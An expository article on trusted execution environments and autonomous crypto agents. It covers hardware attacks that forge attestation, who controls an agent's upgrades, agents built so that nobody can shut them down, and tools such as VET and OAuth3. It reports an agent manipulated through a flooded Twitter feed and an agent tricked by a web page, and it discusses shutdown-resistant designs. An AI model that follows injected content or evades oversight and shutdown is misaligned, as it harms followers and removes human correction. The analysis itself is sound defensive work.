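In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues exploited the missing Merkle tree more directly. Their device silently discards data on its way to memory, so the processor later reads an old value as if it were current. They used it to forge TDX quotes, and it also interferes with AMD's protected machines. A working Merkle tree would catch the stale data. Intel plans to retire SGX in favor of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

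Some attacks on AMD chips use only software, so locking the server room doesn't prevent them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret behind an older AMD chip's attestation keys. *Mior* (2026) shows that whoever controls the hypervisor, the software that manages a server's virtual machines, can read their memory or forge their attestation reports.

### Miller's defense and the long-lived agent

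Miller argued on Zero Knowledge that Intel makes the chip while a cloud company holds it. That argument is strongest if an attacker has to defeat both the chip's protections and the cloud company's security. Since TEE.fail, however, anyone with physical access to the server can defeat the chip's protections for about $1,000, so the cloud company's physical security is the main protection left.

Physical security and reputation are good protection at a large cloud company. *Physical integrity* describes armed guards and biometric checks at Google's data centers, and quotes Dionna Glaze, formerly of Google, who argues that no cloud company would steal from customers when a single whistleblower could ruin it. This supports Miller's point about reputation. But KU Leuven, whose researchers helped build Battering RAM, warns that maintenance staff or a government could carry out the attack without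 leaving a trace. The forum post adds that US authorities can send both companies secret demands. The post describes these as demands for records, so it is unclear whether they could force a company to tap a running machine.

All of this assumes that a cloud company runs the hardware. If an agent instead keeps one wallet key for ten years on a server in its developer's office, the developer has physical custody of the chip, even though the quote is supposed to prove that the developer has no access to the key. The developer also has unlimited time alone with the machine and, if the wallet comes to hold enough money, a reason to attack it. A valid quote from that server is not good evidence that the agent alone controls the wallet, because the developer could have extracted the key or forged the quote.

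This agent's key also has to stay secret for far longer than the trades in Miller's example. If there were a 5% chance each year of somebody breaking into the chip, the key would have about a 60% chance of staying secret for ten years (0.95^10). The agent could change its Twitter password every week, but an ordinary Ethereum account keeps the same key for life, so to change keys the agent would have to keep moving its money to new accounts.

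Miller's defense has a gap even for trades. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest BuilderNet operator could extract the system's configuration secrets and then profit from other people's trades without being detected. Each trade needs to stay hidden only briefly, but the same secrets protect all the trades and last longer, and an attacker can steal them in advance.

Miller's long-term ideal of combining MPC with TEEs holds up better. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a Flashbots forum post that defends the technology and acknowledges Miller's feedback, cites ZIPNet. In that system, breaking a TEE can halt the service but can't reveal what it keeps confidential.

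Multi-party computation (MPC) could split an agent's wallet key among five machines so that any three could sign a payment. If five independent companies ran the machines, a thief would have to break into three of them, but splitting the key would gain nothing if the developer owned all five. The agent's followers would therefore need to know who controls the machines. The machines would also need to recognize the agent's program before signing for it. If they relied only on an attestation quote, a forged quote could get them to sign without anyone stealing the key.

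### Proof of where a machine stands

An ordinary TDX quote does not show where the machine is. According to *Physical integrity*, somebody could run Google's published startup software in a basement and get a quote that looks as if it came from a Google data center. Microsoft's cloud signs a statement that a virtual machine is running there, but customers can't fully check the software underneath. Amazon signs one too, for its Nitro system, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, and customers must trust Amazon outright.

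Intel has designed a more general method, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a hosting company signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Small hosting companies could use it as well as large ones. In the first half of 2026 there was a specification but no tools, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, proposes that organizations endorse machines across different TEE designs.

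Phala, Secret, Nillion and others started an alliance called Proof of Cloud to cover hosts that won't sign anything. People visit a data center and confirm that a particular processor is there. This works on a small scale, but somebody has to verify every processor. The alliance also plans continuous monitoring and a cryptographic check based on the *Proof of Cloud* paper. Neither was running in the first half of 2026, and the alliance's promised public registry was not yet searchable.

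A location check has to cover the connection as well as the machine. SC Media reported that the flaw that lets an attacker divert attested connections affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

For a social media agent, a sound location check would be enough for most purposes if followers believed the host was not helping the developer cheat. But that means trusting a company again, and a reader of the Ritual employee's post asked whether it simply meant trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The employee replied that the attacks depend on possession of the server, which these companies control, and conceded that governments remain a threat. Every network that responded publicly to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who may run its machines or does so now.

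### Chips that outsiders can inspect

The Trustless TEE Initiative aims to remove the need for this trust with an open chip design that outsiders can check. Quintus Kilbourn presented its plans at a salon where Miller also spoke, according to notes titled *Trustless TEEs Initiative*. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* supports the initiative by arguing that today's weaknesses have mostly commercial causes. Intel once protected against replaced memory but dropped that protection for speed, while bank cards and hardware wallets already contain stronger physical defenses. Buyers who cared more about security could pay for a better chip.

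The Merkle tree's history supports that argument, though a defense that works in a bank card may be much harder to build into a fast server. Even if the design is published, a factory could add a hidden circuit, so the initiative also wants independent laboratories to examine samples of the finished chips. The chip would still have to resist physical tampering by its owner.

One part of the project tackles that problem with a signing chip that recreates its key from tiny variations in its silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. Researchers at UCLouvain and SIMPLE-Crypto are working on this in a four-year program. Another part is a method for examining chips without damaging them. The complete open TEE, which an agent would need in order to run safely in its developer's office, still awaited a feasibility study in the first half of 2026.

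## Accountability and the risks of agents that nobody can stop, 2025 and 2026

If an agent's hardware is sound and its quote is genuine, followers know which program is running. But they may be unable to correct the program when it goes wrong, and they may have nobody to hold responsible when it loses their money.

An agent might give money to people with sad stories, using published code that sets no spending limit. Anybody could read the code, confirm that the agent runs it, and see that a good liar could empty the wallet. If the code allows no changes, nobody could prevent this. The liar may be anonymous, and the creator may say that the agent acted alone. The attestation quote would help the creator, because it is evidence that they could not have stepped in.

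### Who can change the program

How an agent stores its keys largely determines whether anybody can correct it. An ordinary TEE encrypts saved data with a key that only one chip has, so an agent's wallet can be lost with its machine. dstack avoids this by letting the keys move between machines.

Miller described a prototype in his forum post *Dstack: speedrunning a p2p Confidential VM*. A new virtual machine registers on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network, and passes its quote to a machine already in the group. That machine checks the quote and sends back a copy of the group's shared key. A smart contract records the hash of the current application, and a script on each machine watches the contract and reloads the application when the hash changes. The prototype took under 1,000 lines of code. Miller called it provocative and left changing the shared key for later. Phala credits him with inspiring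 the full version, which its team built.

*Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes a separate key service that runs on several machines and derives every application's keys from one root key. In the simpler arrangement, each machine holds the whole root key. Any surviving machine can then restore the service, but a thief who breaks into one machine can derive every application's keys. The other arrangement splits the root key among the machines with multi-party computation (MPC), so a thief must break into several of them.

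Each application has its own contract, which lists the versions of the code that may receive its keys. An upgrade under shared control works like this:

1. The developers publish the new code and submit its hash to the contract.
2. The people named in the contract, such as developers, auditors and community representatives, sign their approval on the blockchain.
3. Once enough of them have signed, the contract adds the hash to its list.
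4. The key service starts giving the application's keys to machines that run the new code.

The agent keeps its wallet through these changes. Its application ID also stays the same when its configuration changes, according to zkSecurity (2025), a firm that audited dstack. A follower who recognizes an agent by its wallet address could therefore be dealing with a different program from the one they checked last month. The follower would have to check the blockchain, which records the change, to find out.

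Whoever controls the contract has the final say over the agent. Dstack-TEE's *dstack Examples* include a tutorial on writing custom approval rules, such as a vote on the blockchain, so the same software can produce very different agents:

| Who controls the contract | Who can change the agent | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One developer | The developer, at any time | The developer approves a program that hands over the wallet key |
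| Several people who must sign together | Enough of them acting together | They collude, or take too long in an emergency |
| Holders of a token | Whoever can win a vote | A rich buyer purchases control |
| Nobody | Nobody | Every mistake in the code is permanent |

An agent in the top row can pass all the attestation checks that tee_hee_he passed. Its program is running in a TEE and no human currently has the key, but the developer can get the key later by approving a version that prints it. Checking whether an agent has exclusive control of its accounts therefore requires reading the contract as well as the code.

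Delaying code changes helps with this. Under Phala's upgrade instructions, operators register the new code, then wait for approval and for a timelock, a fixed period before the change takes effect. Followers who dislike the new code can withdraw their money during that time. The delay also holds up urgent repairs, so a contract might sensibly let people pause an agent immediately but make them wait to replace it.

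Some of dstack's features make an agent hard to shut down. The agent's keys survive the loss of a machine, and its creator cannot end it by refusing to pay for the server. *DStack Overview @ SF Pi-rateship Mar 21st*, a set of notes from a 2025 session, explains that anybody can pay for a service and that a community can take over an application whose developers have abandoned it. One suggested use is keeping Minecraft servers running, but fans of an agent that harasses people could keep it running in the same way.

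Withdrawing approval may not stop an agent immediately either. The key service would refuse new machines the keys, but a machine that already had them could presumably keep running until it restarted, unless its software monitored the contract, as Miller's prototype did.

Two consultants from zkSecurity examined parts of dstack between May 26 and June 13, 2025, looking especially at what a hostile host could do. They found that the firmware build trusted the host software that starts the virtual machines, although dstack's design treats that software as untrusted. They also found that the production system included qemu-guest-agent, a standard tool that lets a host send commands into a virtual machine. Both findings matter for an agent because the host is the party it most needs to keep out. The consultants also found that the developers had not documented their decisions about which parts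 of the system to lock down.

Phala addressed the findings in version 0.5.3. However, the audit's scope did not list the key service or the approval contracts. These determine who can change an agent, so the audit is little help in judging whether an outsider could seize control of one. zkSecurity recommended more audits of areas it had not reviewed.

### Locking in a model's mistakes

The most detailed criticism of these agents comes partly from people who build them. Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people experienced in deploying decentralized agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also analyzed ten public recordings, including a panel on agent infrastructure that featured Miller.

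They mainly argue that tamper-proofing protects bad decisions as well as good ones. Language models make things up and are easy to manipulate, and a TEE that keeps humans from interfering also keeps them from correcting the model. One developer compared the situation to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". Another interviewee said that agents on their app published material that broke community norms, and nobody could delete it.

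An attacker can manipulate an agent without breaking its TEE. In Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue tokens and create new agents, attackers filled one agent's Twitter feed with messages about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own. The program still ran as written, so an attestation quote would have been valid before, during and after the attack.

Spore.fun did have a kill switch. If the market value of an agent's token fell for two weeks, the server stopped running the agent. This rule removed unpopular agents, but a harmful agent with enthusiastic investors would keep running. A rule meant to limit harm would have to depend on something closer to harm, such as how fast money was leaving the agent's wallet.

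A developer at a cloud provider told Hu and colleagues that it is very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down for good and won't start again elsewhere. Attestation can show that a program is running on one machine, but it can't show that no copy is running on any other. dstack's portable keys make a shutdown harder to prove, because a copy on a new machine could have the same wallet.

The study's sample is small and consists of insiders, with no regulators or people who had lost money to an agent, so it can't show how often these problems occur. But the interviewees had professional reasons to speak well of the technology, which makes their doubts more persuasive. They also said they had not foreseen many of the difficulties before deployment.

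Hu and colleagues argue that nobody can stop a faulty agent without a kill switch, but that having one returns control to humans and defeats the purpose. This overstates the conflict, because people can keep the power to stop an agent, as tee_hee_he's creators did, without being able to speak for it. A pause button still gives its holder some influence, since they could block a payment or silence the agent before a vote. Requiring several unrelated people to approve a pause would reduce that risk, and the agent would still be the only one using its accounts.

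Hu and colleagues argue that legal responsibility becomes diffuse. Those who might be liable include the original developer, the server owners, and the token holders. The agent itself is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it may run in several countries at once.

That makes enforcement difficult, but some accountability remains. One interviewee's team had not launched the token associated with its agent, yet believed it was legally responsible because it kept the agent running. Ayrey considered a charitable trust for Truth Terminal, with trustees to hold its assets and guide its development. A trust would give an injured person somebody to approach and requires no special hardware, but the creator must be willing to set one up.

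### Two agents from 2026

Andrew Russell's 2026 agent Costanza is a harder case than tee_hee_he because its creator cannot switch it off. If it caused harm, a court order telling Russell to stop it would have no effect. A court could still consider whether releasing it was reckless, so a creator who gives up control of an agent may still be responsible for it. But compensating people afterwards is much worse than being able to stop the harm.

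Even when a creator can't stop an agent, somebody else may be able to. A game developer told Hu and colleagues that most of today's agents collapse when someone cuts off their data feeds or their access to outside services. If an agent depends on a model rented from a company, that company can shut it down, even if nobody planned for that. An agent that runs an open model on rented machines in several countries would be much harder to stop.

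Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the US House, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Lieu's office. Any legal duty to stop an agent has to fall on someone who can stop it. If an agent is built so that nobody can, the duty would have to apply before the agent is released.

Nik Pash created the trading bot Lobstar Wilde, gave it money and told it to avoid mistakes. In February 2026, a stranger on X asked it for four SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to pay for medical treatment. The bot sent 53 million of its own tokens, worth about $250,000 at the time, according to MEXC's *AI Trading Bot ‘Lobstar Wilde’ Accidentally Sends $250K Memecoin Stash* (2026), a repost from the site 36Crypto. The bot later posted that it had meant to send a small amount.

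The recipient sold the tokens within 15 minutes but got only about $40,000, because there were too few buyers at the quoted price. One unconfirmed explanation is that the bot confused 52,439 tokens with 52.439 million. The smaller number would have been worth about $250 at that day's price.

Attestation would not have prevented this. If Lobstar Wilde had been running in a TEE, the quote would only have confirmed that the bot's own program made the payment. A limit of $500 per transfer, or a rule that a human must approve large payments, would have prevented the loss without requiring a more reliable model.

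### Verifying what the model said

A mistake like Lobstar Wilde's also raises the question of what the model decided. The model might have asked for 52,439 tokens and the surrounding software misread the number, or the creator might have made the payment and blamed the bot. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

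tee_hee_he's quote could not settle such a question because its model ran outside the TEE, behind OpenRouter. VET, which stands for Verifiable Execution Traces, is a way to check each part of an agent separately. An identity document lists the agent's model and tools and, for each, the method of verification. The hash of that document is the agent's ID, so an agent with a different model has a different ID. (In dstack, by contrast, the ID survives a change of code.)

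For outside models, VET mainly uses Web Proofs. When a program contacts a website over an ordinary encrypted connection, the site doesn't sign its replies in a way that would convince a third party, so the program's owner could invent one. A Web Proof brings in a second computer, called a notary:

1. The agent's host and the notary use MPC to run the host's side of the connection together. Neither can complete it alone.
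2. The host can read the messages, but the notary cannot.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, which fixes its contents without revealing them.
4. The host shows followers the model's reply and the notary's signature, while keeping secrets such as its API key hidden.

In tests this typically took less than three times as long as a direct call. Proving the model's whole calculation cryptographically would multiply the computation required by roughly 100 to 10,000, which is impractical for large models. Relaying requests through a TEE adds less overhead, but anybody who breaks the TEE can read them. Grigor and colleagues recommend this option for public information such as prices. They combined the two methods in VeriTrade, a trading agent that produces a proof for each decision.

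VET shifts trust to other parties. Followers have to trust that the notary is not helping the host cheat, and that the company behind the model runs the model it advertises. For example, a Web Proof would have shown only what OpenRouter sent, so tee_hee_he would still have relied on OpenRouter.

The host can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a model recommends buying a coin 10% of the time. A host who wants that answer can ask 20 times, with about an 88% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.9^20), and then publish it with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET doesn't prevent this, and they call full independence from the host an aspiration. Putting the program that queries the model in a TEE would help if the code allowed only one attempt.

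In the Lobstar Wilde case, a VET record could have shown whether the model or the surrounding software got the number wrong. That would have helped decide who should pay, but it wouldn't have stopped the transfer.

### OAuth3 and Miller's stated views

Miller has said little in public about whether people should build agents that nobody can stop. Into the Bytecode's interview with him has a chapter on TEE-based internet agents, but its published notes give only the topic. The "Unstoppable TLS" heading in his dstack post refers to web certificates. Every machine in the group can serve the same secure site, so the site stays up when one machine fails. The tee_hee_he launch post was written jointly, so it doesn't establish his own views on shutdown or liability.

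The case for verification in a 2025 podcast was "prove what, not who". This fits attestation well, since an attestation quote identifies a program and not a person. But somebody who has lost money to an agent most needs to know who is responsible for it.

OAuth3 differs from tee_hee_he in that a person keeps the account and lends the agent limited access to it. Miller presented OAuth3 at the San Francisco TEE salon, and the salon notes, *Trustless TEEs Initiative*, describe Teleport's narrow permissions as ideal for limiting what AI agents can do with people's accounts.

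*OAuth3*, an unsigned slide deck, gives the example of an app that asks to post one "safe" tweet per day for a month. After the user sees and approves those terms, a program in a TEE enforces them, as in Teleport, with a daily limit, an expiry date and a content filter. The deck proposes that the user should legally own the virtual machine that holds the accounts, even though the machine restricts how those accounts can be used. If that worked, there would be an identifiable owner when something went wrong.

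Account-Link's *OAuth3 Enclave* is open-source software that applies the idea to AI agents. An agent might ask to create issues (entries in a list of bugs and tasks) for one project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After a human approves that goal, a language model drafts a rule from the goal and GitHub's documentation, and the software turns the rule into a fixed filter. The filter lets the agent send requests to only one address and fill in only the title and the text, and it limits how often the agent can do so. The program in the TEE adds the password-like token itself, so the agent never sees it.

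If a malicious web page later tricks the agent into trying to delete the project, the filter blocks the request. The filter runs without a language model, so the attacker can't use prompt injection to get past it. This is an improvement on Teleport, where GPT-4o judged each post.

The weak point is the drafting, because the human approves a sentence describing the goal, and a model could turn that sentence into a rule that is too broad. Account-Link describes the drafting model as running inside the TEE, but its setup instructions call for a key to Anthropic's service, which suggests that an outside model drafts the rule. Account-Link's related tool, *oauth3-skill*, has the human approve the agent's actual code, which is safer for people who can read code and will take the time to do it.

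OAuth3 would have suited Lobstar Wilde, since OAuth3 can enforce rules such as a cap on transfers. It is less suited to an agent meant to be independent of everyone, because the account's owner can normally withdraw permission.

Some of the ideas around OAuth3 would weaken that safeguard. *OAuth3, Mar 25th*, notes from a 2025 group session, discusses "zero-click" login, in which apps infer consent from context. The slide deck suggests that a user might delegate an account to any app that a chosen curator endorses. A user who never saw the terms has not really agreed to them, and holding that user responsible for what the agent did would be harsh. Account-Link's software can also change the password inside the TEE, so the owner can't get around the rules without visibly breaking the arrangement. The deck raises the possibility of an "undeletable" app that locks its user out, and lists upgrades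 and websites' terms of use among its open questions.
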